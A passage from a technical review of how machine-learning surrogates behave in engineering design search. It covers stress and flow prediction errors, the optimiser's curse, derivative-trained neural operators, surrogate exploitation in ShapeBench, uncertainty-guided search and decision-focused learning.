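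Other stress surrogates make large errors in the same places. The network in *Element-Wise Femoral Stress Prediction* (2026) predicts stress throughout a thigh bone. On a representative bone, its largest errors cluster where the shape is complex and the stress changes steeply. In *PI-GINOT* (2026), which covers stretched test strips, errors are smallest for displacement and largest for the stress field. One strip has among the largest stress-field errors in the set, but its predicted peak stress is within 1% and its total force almost matches the simulation.

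Errors of opposite sign cancel in a sum, so a network that is wrong at thousands of points can still predict the total force accurately, unless most of its errors have the same sign. Errors don't cancel this way in a peak value, so the good peak on that strip may be partly luck. Parekh and Bekemeyer (2026), in *Goal-Driven Adaptive Sampling Strategies for Machine Learning Models Predicting Fields*, make a related point about aircraft, where improving drag predictions may not improve the predicted pressure field, and vice versa.

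A surrogate for the whole field can also predict peaks well. The model in *A Hybrid Conditional Diffusion-DeepONet Framework for High-Fidelity Stress Prediction in Hyperelastic Materials* (2026) predicts maximum stress to within 2.07% for rubber-like samples with one void and 0.28% for samples with several. One part of the model reconstructs the pattern of stress and another predicts its magnitude. On the single-void samples, this design reduced the peak error by 82% compared with using the pattern-building part alone. The separate treatment of magnitude means the model isn't a purely uniform predictor, but it didn't need to be trained on any design decision.

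### Weighting, capacity or data

To tell these causes apart, researchers have to change one thing at a time, as several of the studies do. The rows on cars come from an experiment in which Sharpe and colleagues trained a network called Transolver to predict the pressure on a car's surface. They trained it on DrivAerML, a public set of about 500 variants of one car.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Effect on the error |
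|---|---|---|
| Loss: strain energy instead of displacement (Cao and Song) | Network and 1,024 blocks | Median stress error 6.1 times lower |
| Network size: 20 million to 354 million parameters (Sharpe and colleagues) | 400 cars, same training budget | Varies by 2.6%, with no clear trend |
| Four times the training computation | 400 cars | About 4% lower |
| Twice as many cars | Network | About 12% lower |
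| Inputs: adding the conditions at the boundaries | GeoTransolver and the flow problems | Velocity error 5.9 times lower |
| Data: leaving out a family of shapes | ISLA and the test problems | Almost unchanged |
| Data: leaving out kinds of enclosure or inlet layout | ISLA and the test problems | Velocity error 3.8 to 8.4 times higher |

The car results count against premise 1, at least for this task. If the network had been too small, making it almost 18 times larger should have helped. When Sharpe and colleagues trained the same kind of network on a single car, it reproduced that car's surface pressure with an error of about 0.9%, compared with about 4% for the best result on unseen cars. So it could represent the detail of one car but couldn't predict it for a new one. This doesn't prove that it could represent 400 cars equally well at once. The experiment also measured average pressure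 error, so limited capacity might still make predictions worse around a small feature such as a mirror without affecting the result much.

More cars would probably keep reducing the error, but it's unclear how far. Sharpe and colleagues estimate that even with unlimited cars, the error would level off about 21% below the lowest they achieved. That estimate depends on runs with very few cars. If they use only the runs with at least 100 cars, a curve that falls to zero fits slightly better. Some of the remaining error comes from the simulations, because each one averages an unsteady flow over a limited time.

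The kind of data can matter more than the amount. ISLA did about as well on blob-shaped bodies with or without them in its training data, presumably because it had learned enough from other shapes. But after training only on boxes, it was worse than the trivial prediction on spheres, hemispheres and ducts. Sharpe found a similar problem with aerofoils, where every network's errors rose by a factor of 4 to 15 when the test flows met the aerofoil at angles outside the training range. Putting extra weight on the drag would not have added those angles to the training data.

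A badly weighted loss does not always fully explain a network's poor predictions. The AeroZoo networks predict velocity, pressure and five turbulence quantities. In networks without information about the boundaries, the turbulence quantities made up 64% of the training loss and pressure only 17%, and the pressure predictions were poor, as premise 1 would lead one to expect. But ISLA learned pressure well with the same loss weights, so Sharpe and colleagues conclude that the weighting alone cannot explain the failure.

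Training a network to predict more quantities can even improve its other predictions. When Sharpe also trained ISLA on pressure, velocity and friction at the boundaries, its average pressure error inside the fluid fell by 37%, and its velocity error fell slightly. Physical quantities constrain one another, so learning one can help with another even if they compete for the network's capacity. However, each training step took 46% longer, and the velocity error rose slightly in boxes whose outlet is beside the inlet.

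### When the margin is smaller than the error

In materials discovery, an accurate predictor can give a poor list of candidates even if it neglects no variable. A crystal is thermodynamically stable if no competing combination of compounds made from the same elements has lower energy. Researchers screen many candidates by predicting how far each one's energy lies above or below that of its lowest-energy competitor. For many plausible candidates this difference is small, so even a small error can make an unstable crystal appear stable, or a stable one unstable.

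Suppose a search covers 1,000 stable crystals, each 20 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom below the stability boundary, and 9,000 unstable ones, each 30 meV above it. If a model's prediction errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 30 meV, its average absolute error is about 24 meV. It will label about 748 of the stable crystals as stable, but also about 1,428 of the unstable ones, so about two-thirds of the crystals it labels stable will be unstable. If the unstable crystals were instead 150 meV above the boundary, the same model would produce practically no false positives.

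Matbench Discovery, a benchmark that Riebesell and colleagues published in 2025, scores models on both their energy errors and how well they sort crystals into stable and unstable. Riebesell and colleagues found that accurate energy models can have unexpectedly high false-positive rates for this reason. The model in the example has errors that are too large for the distances involved. It predicts only one number per crystal, so the false positives don't come from a trade-off with other predictions. Requiring a prediction at least 30 meV below the boundary would cut the false positives to about 205, but the researchers would then find only 369 of the 1,000 stable crystals.

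Car designers face a similar problem when they compare two versions of the same car. Suppose the true drag coefficients are 0.250 and 0.252, and a predictor makes independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.003, about 1% of the drag. It will rank the two cars in the wrong order 32% of the time. A predictor that overestimates every car's drag coefficient by exactly 0.010 has a much larger average error but always ranks them correctly.

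For this reason, *A Blueprint for Self-Evolving Coding Agents in Vehicle Aerodynamic Drag Prediction* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) judges drag predictors partly by how well they rank designs. Coding agents propose and revise the programs that train the predictors, and an automatic evaluation keeps the better programs. The best system reached a sign accuracy of 0.918, meaning it predicted the direction of a difference in drag correctly about 92% of the time. Ren and colleagues still run a full simulation when a prediction is uncertain or a car is unfamiliar. Their predictors give only the drag, so the result doesn't show whether a model of the whole flow would rank cars equally well.

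### Right orbits, wrong forces

A design may also depend on a quantity that the surrogate was never trained to predict. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict each planet's next position, using 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system. Its R-squared on new solar systems was above 0.9999. After they trained it further on a small sample of the true gravitational forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest badly.

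They also trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and searched for a formula that would reproduce its answers. For five samples of solar systems, they found five different formulas, none close to Newton's law. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model that received the true masses, relative positions and relative velocities. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa compares this to the difference between Kepler and Newton. Both could predict the planets' positions well, but Newton's ideas also worked on new problems.

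A model can score well on predicting a planet's position a week ahead without accounting for gravity. Earth moves about 7° around its orbit in a week. Assuming that it will repeat last week's movement in a straight line gives an error of roughly 1.4% of the orbit's radius, or an R-squared of 0.9998. This shortcut fails on the half of the data with six-month steps, so the transformer must have learned something better. But a rule about the shapes of orbits could be enough, without any law of force.

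The study is weaker evidence about uniform weighting than it may seem. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and trained the transformer to pick the right one, after finding that squared error on the raw coordinates worked less well. They also tested whether a model trained on one quantity would adapt easily to another, not whether it neglects some of its own targets.

Researchers took a model trained to predict the next move in the board game Othello and trained it further to reconstruct the board. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. This suggests that the model had kept enough information for its original task and lost some of the rest.

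The pump's seal temperature is one of the 1,000 training targets, so its error counts in the loss. The seal's lifetime is not a target, and a model that predicts temperatures well could still be hard to adapt to predicting lifetimes. An engineer who has a reliable formula for lifetime can apply it to the predicted temperatures, just as an astronomer can use Newton's law of gravity to calculate forces from predicted positions and known masses. Quantities for which nobody has a formula are harder, though building in some known physics may help. Vafa and colleagues point to earlier work in which a graph network recovered Newton's law of gravity from orbital data, after its designers had built his laws of motion into it.

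## What happens when an optimiser searches a learned model

Most tests of a surrogate measure its error on designs from the same source as its training data. A design search is a harder test because it compares many designs and keeps the one with the best prediction, so it tends to pick designs whose performance the surrogate overestimates. The search also moves towards unusual designs, for which the surrogate has little data, because the engineer wants something better than the existing examples.

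### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the option with the highest estimate turns out worse than estimated on average, even if each estimate is unbiased. Suppose ten pump housings all keep the seal 10 °C below its temperature limit, and a surrogate estimates this margin for each housing. Its errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2 °C. The highest of the ten estimates will average 13.1 °C, about 3 °C more than the chosen housing's true margin. With 1,000 equal housings the average overestimate is 6.5 °C, and with a million it is nearly 10 °C.

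The regret in this example is zero because the housings are equally good, and the engineer is only wrong about the margin. The curse causes regret when the surrogate is less reliable about some designs than others. Suppose ten familiar housings have a true margin of 10 °C and rating errors with a standard deviation of 1 °C, while ten unfamiliar ones have a true margin of 8 °C and a standard deviation of 4 °C. An unfamiliar housing will get the highest rating about 87% of the time, and choosing it loses 2 °C of margin.

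Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each rating towards what the engineer expected beforehand, and to pull unreliable ratings harder. If the engineer expects margins to average $\mu$ and to vary between housings with standard deviation $\tau$, a rating $r$ whose error has standard deviation $\sigma$ becomes

$$\mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(r-\mu).$$

With $\mu = 9$ °C and $\tau = 1$ °C, a familiar housing's rating drops from 11.5 °C to 10.25 °C. An unfamiliar one's drops from 14.2 °C to 9.3 °C, so the familiar housing now has the higher rating. If the expectations and error sizes are right, the adjusted rating of the chosen housing is correct on average, however many designs the search compares. The formula works for any predicted quantity and doesn't depend on what the pump is for. Finding $\sigma$ for each design is difficult, however, because an ordinary network gives no estimate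 of its own error.

### Searching beyond the training data

Xue, Ooi and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design*, studied patterned metal surfaces that let some radio frequencies through and block others. Each design is an 18-by-18 grid of metal or empty cells. Symmetry leaves 45 free choices, giving about 35 trillion possible patterns. The researchers spent about two months simulating 10,000 random patterns and used 8,000 of them to train a surrogate. Its average error on unseen random patterns was between 0.02 and 0.03. They counted a search as successful if an accurate solver confirmed that the design's transmission was within 0.1 of the target, on average across the frequency range.

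The surrogate's error looks well below this tolerance. But when a particle swarm (a group of candidates that move towards the best designs found so far) searched using only the surrogate, it succeeded in 10% of runs for a band-stop surface, which blocks a band of frequencies, and in none for a band-pass surface, which transmits one. In most runs, the surrogate had predicted a mismatch below 0.05. The band-pass result is surprising because patterns close to that target were more common in the training data. Xue and colleagues suggest that the surrogate was biased towards predicting band-pass responses for unfamiliar patterns, which led the search to false optima.

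They then changed the search so that each candidate moved only towards its own best design instead of one shared by the whole swarm. With the same surrogate, success rose to 28% for band-stop and 99% for band-pass. Some of the gain may have come from the solver checking more distinct designs. The new search recorded its best current candidate at each of 30 steps for the solver to check at the end, while the original recorded the shared best, which changed only when the search found a design with a better prediction. Still, the surrogate's test error was the same for both searches, so an engineer could not have predicted from that error alone whether a search would succeed. When the search used the solver instead of the surrogate, 79% of band-stop runs and all band-pass runs succeeded, so some of the band-stop failures were due to the search.

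### Why rankings and slopes matter

If a search only compares designs, surrogate errors that preserve their ranking don't change which design it selects, as in the earlier drag example. With many design variables, comparing designs one by one becomes slow, so engineers often follow the slope of the predicted merit instead, until it reaches zero.

Two surrogates can have the same squared error but very different slopes. Suppose a cooling rib works best at position $z = 0$, the cost of placing it elsewhere is $J(z) = z^2$, and the search covers positions from $-1$ to 1. Compare these two surrogates:

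$$\hat J_A(z) = z^2 + 0.05, \qquad \hat J_B(z) = z^2 + 0.05\sqrt{2}\,\sin(6\pi z).$$

Surrogates A and B both have a mean squared error of 0.0025. Surrogate A is wrong by the same amount everywhere, so its slope is exactly right and a downhill search ends at 0. Surrogate B has small ripples, which make its slope wrong by up to 1.33. A search that starts at 0.9 and moves downhill in small steps gets stuck in a ripple at about 0.53, where the true cost is 0.285. A search of the whole range would find B's lowest point, at about $-0.08$, where the true cost is 0.006, but such a search is rarely practical with 160 variables.

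### Training on derivatives

One remedy is to train the surrogate on slopes as well as values. Luo, O'Leary-Roseberry and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient PDE-Constrained Optimization Under High-Dimensional Uncertainty Using Derivative-Informed Neural Operators*, did this for neural operators, the networks that map whole functions to whole functions. Gong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Shape Derivative-Informed Neural Operators with Application to Risk-Averse Shape Optimization*, extended the method to changing shapes under the name Shape-DINO. Their network takes a list of numbers $z$ that describes the shape and a description $m$ of uncertain conditions, such as the incoming wind. It predicts the state $u$, which for a flow problem is the velocity and pressure throughout the fluid. Training minimises

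$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\lVert \hat u-u\rVert^2+\lVert D_z\hat u-D_z u\rVert^2+\lVert D_m\hat u-D_m u\rVert^2\Big],$$

where $D_z u$ is the rate at which every part of the state changes with each design variable, and $D_m u$ is the same for the uncertain conditions. For the pump, with wall thickness and rib position as the design variables, $D_z u$ would add 2,000 numbers to the 1,000 that describe each housing.

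The simulator can compute these derivatives with little extra work. It solves a nonlinear flow as a series of linear systems, and the derivatives require just one more system with many right-hand sides. Once the simulator has factorised the matrix, each right-hand side takes very little computation. In Gong and colleagues' flow problems, the derivatives added about 20–25% to the computation for each simulation.

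None of the three terms in the loss says what makes a shape good. The engineer supplies that later, as a formula $Q(u,z)$, and the chain rule gives the slope:

$$\frac{dQ}{dz} = \frac{\partial Q}{\partial u}\,D_z u + \frac{\partial Q}{\partial z}.$$

The formula uses the derivatives of the seal temperature if the engineer wants a cool seal, and other derivatives from the same network if the engineer later wants a stiffer wall. The developers have to decide in advance which variables the engineer may change and over what range, but they don't have to decide what the engineer will want.

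Gong and colleagues also prove a bound that explains why slopes matter. Suppose the true cost $J$ is strongly convex, meaning that it forms a single bowl whose curvature is at least $\lambda$ everywhere. Let $z^\ast$ be the best design, $z^\dagger$ a design where a search of the surrogate stops, and $g$ the size of the surrogate's slope error at $z^\dagger$. Then

$$\lVert z^\dagger-z^\ast\rVert \le \frac{g}{\lambda}, \qquad J(z^\dagger)-J(z^\ast)\le\frac{g^2}{2\lambda}.$$

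If the search stops inside the allowed range, the surrogate's slope is zero there, so the true slope equals the slope error $g$. In such a bowl, the slope at a distance $r$ from the bottom is at least $\lambda r$, so $r$ can't exceed $g/\lambda$, which is the first bound. For the rib, $\lambda$ is 2 and surrogate B's slope error where the search stops is 1.07. This gives bounds of 0.53 for the distance and 0.285 for the regret, which match the actual values. Halving the slope error cuts the bound on regret to a quarter, whereas halving the worst error in merit only halves the earlier bound, which is twice that error.

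Many real design problems have several local minima, so the theorem may apply only near a good design. It also requires the model's slope error to be small where the search stops, and nobody knows that point beforehand. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that training usually can't guarantee a small error everywhere, so they minimise the average error. Training on derivatives therefore doesn't guarantee a small worst-case error, though it gives the network more information about the function between the sampled designs.

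### What Shape-DINO achieved

Gong and colleagues compared networks with the same architecture and training settings, with and without the derivative terms. The task was to reshape an object in a two-dimensional channel to reduce the energy the flow loses to viscosity. The shape had 162 variables, and the flow could come from either of two directions at uncertain speeds. The surrogate trained with derivatives led to designs at least as good as those from direct optimisation with the simulator, using nearly ten times fewer flow simulations, including those for training. Without derivatives, the surrogate did no better than direct optimisation with the same number of simulations.

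The three-dimensional problem was a tower in the wind, with 160 shape variables and only 384 training samples. For one wind direction, the error in the predicted flow was 7.22% for networks trained with derivatives and 18.91% for those trained without them. For the other direction, the errors were 4.13% and 12.55%. An optimiser then used the same networks, without retraining, to reduce either the horizontal force on the tower or its bending moment. The derivative-trained networks led to slimmer towers with smaller and less variable loads, while the others led to bulkier, sometimes twisted towers.

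The 3D evidence is weaker than the 2D evidence because the researchers trained each network only once. They also couldn't feasibly run a full reference optimisation, so they compared the towers with one optimised by simulation for average wind, without accounting for variable wind. The experiments also don't show how much of the benefit comes from better slopes, because derivatives are additional data and made the predicted flows more accurate too.

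Because the networks are trained without a specific objective, the computing time spent on training can be spread over many design problems. On one processor core, a single 3D flow simulation took about 12 minutes. A search that tests each shape under 1,024 wind samples would need more than eight days of computing per step for one wind direction, while the network takes a few thousandths of a second. In a simpler problem involving flow through a porous block, Gong and colleagues reused networks trained on 512 samples for two new target flow profiles, one of which no allowed shape could achieve. The network trained with derivatives came closer to each target than the one trained without them. Luo and colleagues also report that their networks can be reused for new objectives and attitudes to risk with almost no extra computation.

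This is evidence against premise 4, which says that only a goal can fix the problem. Derivative training greatly improved design in these problems without using any information about what the designs were for. However, it doesn't close the capacity gap. Shape-DINO compresses the state into a few hundred patterns (200 in the tower problem), keeping those that account for the most variance. A pump seal that varied independently of everything else could be lost at this stage, as it was in the earlier example with 27 internal numbers. The derivative terms couldn't restore it, because they cover only the patterns that remain.

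### Where searches exploit a surrogate

*ShapeBench* (Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) shows how often searches run into a surrogate's errors in practice. It contains 103 aerodynamic design tasks, each with a surrogate and, for most kinds of shape, a more accurate solver to check the results. In the single-point aerofoil task, a search varies 18 numbers to maximise the ratio of lift to drag at one angle and speed. Without further limits, searches produced thin, strongly curved aerofoils with predicted ratios of 400 to 700, which Fazliani and colleagues call aerodynamically meaningless. The surrogate also outputs a confidence score for each prediction, which was close to zero for these shapes, but the objective did not include it.

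The researchers then added penalties for low confidence and for breaking engineering limits, such as a minimum thickness. After a final refinement, four search methods reached almost the same aerofoil, with a predicted ratio of about 360. XFOIL, the conventional aerofoil program used as the reference, gave about 327, roughly 9% lower. The surrogate still overestimated the ratio, but the design was reasonable. The researchers had also tightened the limit on the aerofoil's twisting force because they knew the surrogate's predictions of it were slightly off, and this margin helped keep the final designs within the real limit.

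The multi-point task asks for the lowest average drag at six levels of lift, with similar limits. The surrogate's predictions for the best designs from the top four methods were within 0.50% of XFOIL's, and the surrogate and XFOIL ranked the designs in the same order. Fazliani and colleagues attribute the larger error in the single-point task to dividing lift by drag, which magnifies errors, and to the best designs being at the edge of the region where the surrogate was confident. Averaging over six conditions may also help, since an error at one of them then has less effect on the choice.

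Surrogates that predict a whole field can fail in the same way. One such surrogate predicts pressure and friction across the surface of an aircraft whose body blends into its wings. When the researchers minimised total drag, every method arrived at an extremely stubby aircraft with a predicted drag coefficient of 0.003 to 0.004, compared with 0.027 for a reference design. According to aerodynamic theory, the drag from producing lift should alone exceed the predicted total for such a short, wide shape. When the researchers then required a longer wingspan relative to the wing's area, the search moved to a different corner of the design space with other implausible predictions.

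The car task gave a similar result. All four methods reached a drag coefficient of about 0.065, roughly a quarter of an ordinary car's, with the rear of the car almost touching the ground. Of the 20 design variables, 13 were at the edge of their allowed range, and narrowing the ranges pushed even more to the edge. No solver was available to check this car, so the only evidence that the search exploited errors in the model is the implausible drag and the number of variables at their limits. The researchers recommend adding a limit on ground clearance, a requirement the original objective left out. A search run against an oracle's estimates of safety could also exploit errors in those estimates.

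Some bad results come from the search rather than the surrogate. In another task with the blended aircraft, three methods tried to maximise the ratio of lift to friction and ended about 5% below the best known design. The same methods reached the higher value with the same surrogate when they started from better designs, so the first searches had stopped at a worse local optimum.

### Using uncertainty to guide a search

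An engineer can also estimate where the surrogate is unreliable. A common method is to train several networks from different random starting points and measure how much their predictions disagree. Xue and colleagues compared an ensemble of ten networks with a cheaper check that needs only one. For their thin metal surfaces, the laws of electromagnetism require the transmitted signal $T$ and the reflected signal $R$ to satisfy

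$$\operatorname{Re}(T)=1+\operatorname{Re}(R), \qquad \operatorname{Im}(T)=\operatorname{Im}(R),$$

where Re and Im are the real and imaginary parts of each signal. The amount by which a prediction breaks these equations serves as its uncertainty. If the surrogate predicts $\operatorname{Re}(T)=0.62$ and $\operatorname{Re}(R)=-0.30$, for example, it breaks the first equation by 0.08.

This score identified predictions with large errors about as well as the ensemble did. Its rank correlation with error was 0.53 to 0.75, compared with 0.54 to 0.75 for the ensemble. The physics check can't detect an error that shifts $T$ and $R$ by the same amount, because the equations still hold. It also requires the surrogate to predict reflection, although the design targets concern only transmission. A surrogate trained to predict only transmission could not have used this check, so predicting more of the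 state was an advantage.

Guiding the search towards uncertain designs did not help by itself. Success on the difficult band-stop target was 23% with the physics check and 24% with the ensemble, compared with 28% for the surrogate alone. Xue and colleagues did better when they also ran the accurate solver on one promising candidate at each step. The search then moved towards designs that the solver had confirmed as good, and explored uncertain designs when progress stopped. Success rose to 45% with the physics check and 52% with the ensemble, a difference that was not statistically significant. A run took 158 seconds with the physics check and 1,419 seconds when the solver evaluated every candidate. They did not test the solver checks without the uncertainty scores, so the results don't show how much the scores contributed.

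Whether to seek or avoid uncertainty depends on whether the engineer can check the model's predictions. If a solver is available, an uncertain design is worth trying because running the solver will reveal a bad prediction. If the engineer has only a fixed set of past results, it is safer to subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each design's predicted merit.

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021) developed another method for a fixed dataset in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*. Instead of estimating uncertainty, they train the model to give low ratings to the designs that a search would otherwise overrate. During training, a small search starts from known designs $d$ and follows the model's slope uphill to new designs $d'$. The training loss is

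$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat m(d)-m(d))^2\big]+\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\hat m(d')\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\hat m(d)\big]\Big).$$

The first term keeps the ratings $\hat m$ of known designs close to their measured merit $m$. The second lowers the ratings of designs that the small search reaches and raises the ratings of known designs. Trabucco and colleagues report that this method outperformed several earlier ones on problems that included proteins, robot bodies and superconducting materials. It may also mark down new designs that really are better, and a larger $\alpha$ makes this more likely.

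### Which remedies need a goal

These remedies differ in whether the predictor has to be trained for a particular goal.

| Remedy | Does training the predictor require the goal? | What the engineer has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Pulling ratings towards prior expectations | No | Prior expectations and the size of the errors |
| Training on derivatives | No | The design variables and their ranges |
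| Ensembles and physics checks | No | Several networks, or a known physical law |
| Penalising uncertainty or adding engineering limits during the search | No | The merit formula and the limits |
| Checking promising designs with a solver | No, unless the results become training data | The merit formula and a solver |
| Conservative objective models | Yes | Measured merit for past designs |

Training a conservative objective model requires the goal, because whether a prediction overrates a design depends on what the engineer wants. Predicting a seal temperature 10 °C too low overrates the housing if the seal should stay cool, but may underrate it if another customer wants the seal to warm up quickly in a cold climate. The model would then need retraining. The other remedies in the table can leave the predictor unchanged when the goal changes. Even Xue and colleagues, whose target determined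 which patterns the solver checked, used the solver's results to guide the search without retraining the surrogate.

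## Training a predictor on the quality of the decisions it leads to

Decision-focused learning trains a predictor on regret instead of prediction error. It tests premise 4, the claim that fixing missed variables requires a goal. Most of the evidence comes from operations research, on problems such as planning routes, choosing investments and ordering stock.

### From prediction error to decision loss

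The usual alternative, predict-then-optimise, has two separate steps. Suppose a manufacturer stocks two pump housings, A and B, and has to pick one for each customer. First, a model predicts each housing's lifetime cost from what the manufacturer knows about the customer, such as the water temperature and hours of use. Then an optimiser picks the housing with the lower predicted cost. Comparing two housings is trivial, but finding the cheapest route through a road network takes a program. Developers train the model to reduce its squared error on past examples, without using the optimiser.

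Let $c$ be the list of true costs and $\hat c$ the list of predicted ones. A decision $w$ specifies how much of each item to use, so its true cost is $c^\top w$. Let $w^*(\hat c)$ be the allowed decision that looks cheapest according to the prediction. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, proposed training on the decision loss:

$$\ell(\hat c, c) = c^\top w^*(\hat c) - c^\top w^*(c).$$

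This is the regret for one example, the amount by which the true cost of the decision based on the prediction exceeds the lowest cost achievable with perfect knowledge.

Suppose that for one customer housing A will really cost $5,000 and housing B $8,000. If the model predicts $7,000 for A and $6,900 for B, the manufacturer picks B and spends $3,000 more than it had to. Training normally follows the slope of this loss, but the slope here is zero. Raising the prediction for B to $6,950 doesn't change the loss, because the manufacturer still picks B. Once the prediction passes $7,000, the manufacturer picks A, and the loss drops to zero and stays there. Liu describes the possible cost lists in a linear problem as forming cones, each with its own best decision. The slope is zero inside a cone, and the loss can jump at the boundary between two cones.

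Elmachtoub and Grigas avoid this with a substitute called the SPO+ loss:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{SPO+}}(\hat c, c) = \max_{w}\,(c - 2\hat c)^\top w + 2\hat c^\top w^*(c) - c^\top w^*(c),$$

where the maximum is over all allowed decisions. It is convex in the prediction and never smaller than the decision loss. For two options it has a simple form. If A is really cheaper by $D$ and the model predicts that it is cheaper by $\hat D$, the loss is $\max(0, D - 2\hat D)$. It is zero once the predicted gap is at least half the true one, and it rises steadily as the predicted gap shrinks or reverses, which gives training a slope to follow.

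| Predicted costs of A and B | Housing chosen | Squared error | Decision loss | SPO+ loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 7 | A | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 and 6.9 | B | 5.21 | 3 | 3.2 |
| 25 and 28 | A | 800 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows that neither decision-based loss penalizes very inaccurate cost predictions if they lead to the right choice. This could matter for an oracle whose answers people take literally.

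Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that, under mild conditions, minimising the average SPO+ loss also minimises the average decision loss. But Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020) point out in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* that this guarantee requires a model class that contains the true relation, and they expect plain prediction to do better in that case.

These losses are also difficult to apply to engineering design because computing regret requires the true cost of whatever the model might choose. Route-planning benchmarks record the cost of every road, but an engineer who has simulated 500 housings doesn't know how good a new one proposed by a search would be. Training on regret would mean running the simulator repeatedly. The results on decision-focused learning therefore apply more directly to repeated choices among known options than to the search for new designs.

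### A better fit and a worse route

Liu gives an example in which a model with a better fit leads to worse decisions. A driver chooses between two routes. One always costs 1, and the cost of the other depends on a condition $x$, such as the weather, which runs from 0 to 8. The cheaper route switches from one to the other at about $x = 1$. A straight line fitted by least squares puts the switch near $x = 4$, so the driver takes the wrong route whenever $x$ is between 1 and 4. Another line has a lower R-squared but puts the switch in the right place, so the driver's decisions are nearly optimal.

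For example, suppose the second route costs 4.5 when $x$ is below 1 and 0.5 otherwise, and all values of $x$ are equally common. Its average cost is then 1. A least-squares line always passes through the average of the data, here a cost of 1 at $x = 4$, so the driver will switch routes at 4 however many trips the data cover. This line has an R-squared of 0.33, and the average trip costs 0.75. A line that crosses 1 at $x = 1$ has an R-squared of at most 0.12, but the average trip costs about 0.56, the lowest possible.

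Liu also considers raising the second route's cost by 5 whenever $x$ is below 1. The best choice stays the same, since that route was already too expensive there. But in the version with these numbers, the least-squares switching point would move from 4 to about 4.8, because squared error gives so much weight to the large costs.

The straight line contributes to the wrong choices as much as the loss does. A decision tree with a single split could represent the step in the costs, so even if trained on squared error alone, it would learn the values 4.5 and 0.5 and always lead to the correct choice. The example supports premise 1, because the linear model is too simple to fit everything and training uses its limited flexibility to reduce the largest errors. But it doesn't support premise 4, because either a goal or a better model would solve the problem.

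### How the goal changes the training signal

Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, show how training on regret relates to training on squared error. They start with problems whose cost is curved, so that the best decision shifts smoothly as the predicted costs change. Let $e = \hat c - c$ be the prediction error. The gradient of the squared error with respect to the prediction is $e$, up to a constant factor. The gradient of the regret is $e$ after a projection that removes the parts that don't affect the decision.

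Suppose an engineer divides a fixed flow of coolant among three channels, with $w_i$ the flow through channel $i$. Each channel has a predicted cost per litre, and an additional cost of $\tfrac12(w_1^2+w_2^2+w_3^2)$ discourages sending all the coolant through one channel. If the model overestimates all three costs per litre by 3, the engineer divides the flow as before, because the total is fixed. If it overestimates them by 4, 3 and 2, only the differences between these errors affect the division. The projection subtracts the average error and leaves 1, 0 and −1. The possible divisions of the flow lie on a plane, and the projection removes the part of the error that is perpendicular to it.

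If the third channel is shut and would stay shut after any small change in the predictions, every litre added to the first channel must come from the second, so the possible changes lie along a line. The errors 4, 3 and 2 project onto this line as 0.5, −0.5 and 0, and the error for the closed channel no longer affects the result.

The general formula is

$$\nabla_{\hat c}\,\text{regret} = \left[H^{-1} - H^{-1}J^\top\left(JH^{-1}J^\top\right)^{-1}JH^{-1}\right]e,$$

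where $H$ is the curvature of the known part of the cost and each row of $J$ is a constraint that currently limits the decision. Errors count for more in directions where the cost curves gently, because there they shift the decision further. The formula requires positive curvature in every direction and independent constraints. It also holds only while small changes in the prediction leave the same constraints binding.

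In these problems, the goal only filters the prediction error used as a training signal. Filtering helps a model that cannot remove all its errors at once, because training can focus on the errors that affect the decision. A model that can predict every cost correctly doesn't need the filter, since both gradients are zero when $e$ is zero.

The projection also explains why the decision loss is flat in linear problems. The best decision is usually a corner of the allowed set, where the constraints block every small movement, so the projection removes the entire error. Lee and colleagues address this in their training method, PEAR, by adding a little artificial curvature. They also add back some of the removed error, scaled to a tenth of the length of the remaining error. The removed error doesn't affect the current decision, but correcting it can move the prediction to a point where the decision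 changes.

### When plain prediction learns faster

Decision-focused training has the better guarantee when the model is misspecified. If there is enough data and the optimizer finds the minimum, this training selects the model in its class that leads to the best decisions. Least squares selects the closest fit, and its regret may persist however much data it has, as the two-route example shows.

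When the model class does contain the truth, the order reverses. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, prove this for a broad range of smooth, nonlinear problems. They compare fitting a model by maximum likelihood with choosing the model parameters whose decisions would have performed best on past data. With $n$ examples, the regret of both methods shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. But with enough data, the regret from maximum likelihood is no more likely than the other method's to exceed any given amount. This is because maximum likelihood gives the most precise parameter estimates that a large sample allows. Simulations of stock ordering and investment showed similar trends with smaller samples.

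If demand follows a normal distribution, the shop that should order the 80th percentile of demand can calculate it from estimates of the mean and standard deviation. Decision-focused training would choose the order that would have cost least on past days, which is the 80th percentile of the recorded demands. With many records, its average regret is about 51% higher than the normal formula's, because it uses only how many records lie above or below the order, not how far away they are. If demand follows an exponential distribution, the normal formula leads the shop to order 1.84 times the average demand, rather than the optimal 1.61 times. More data will never correct this, though here the mistake adds only about 1% to the expected cost.

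Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*, study models that are only slightly wrong. Decision-focused training reduces the lasting bias in the decision but makes it more sensitive to the particular sample, so whether it works better than other methods depends on how wrong the model is. They also find that some kinds of misspecification don't affect the decision.

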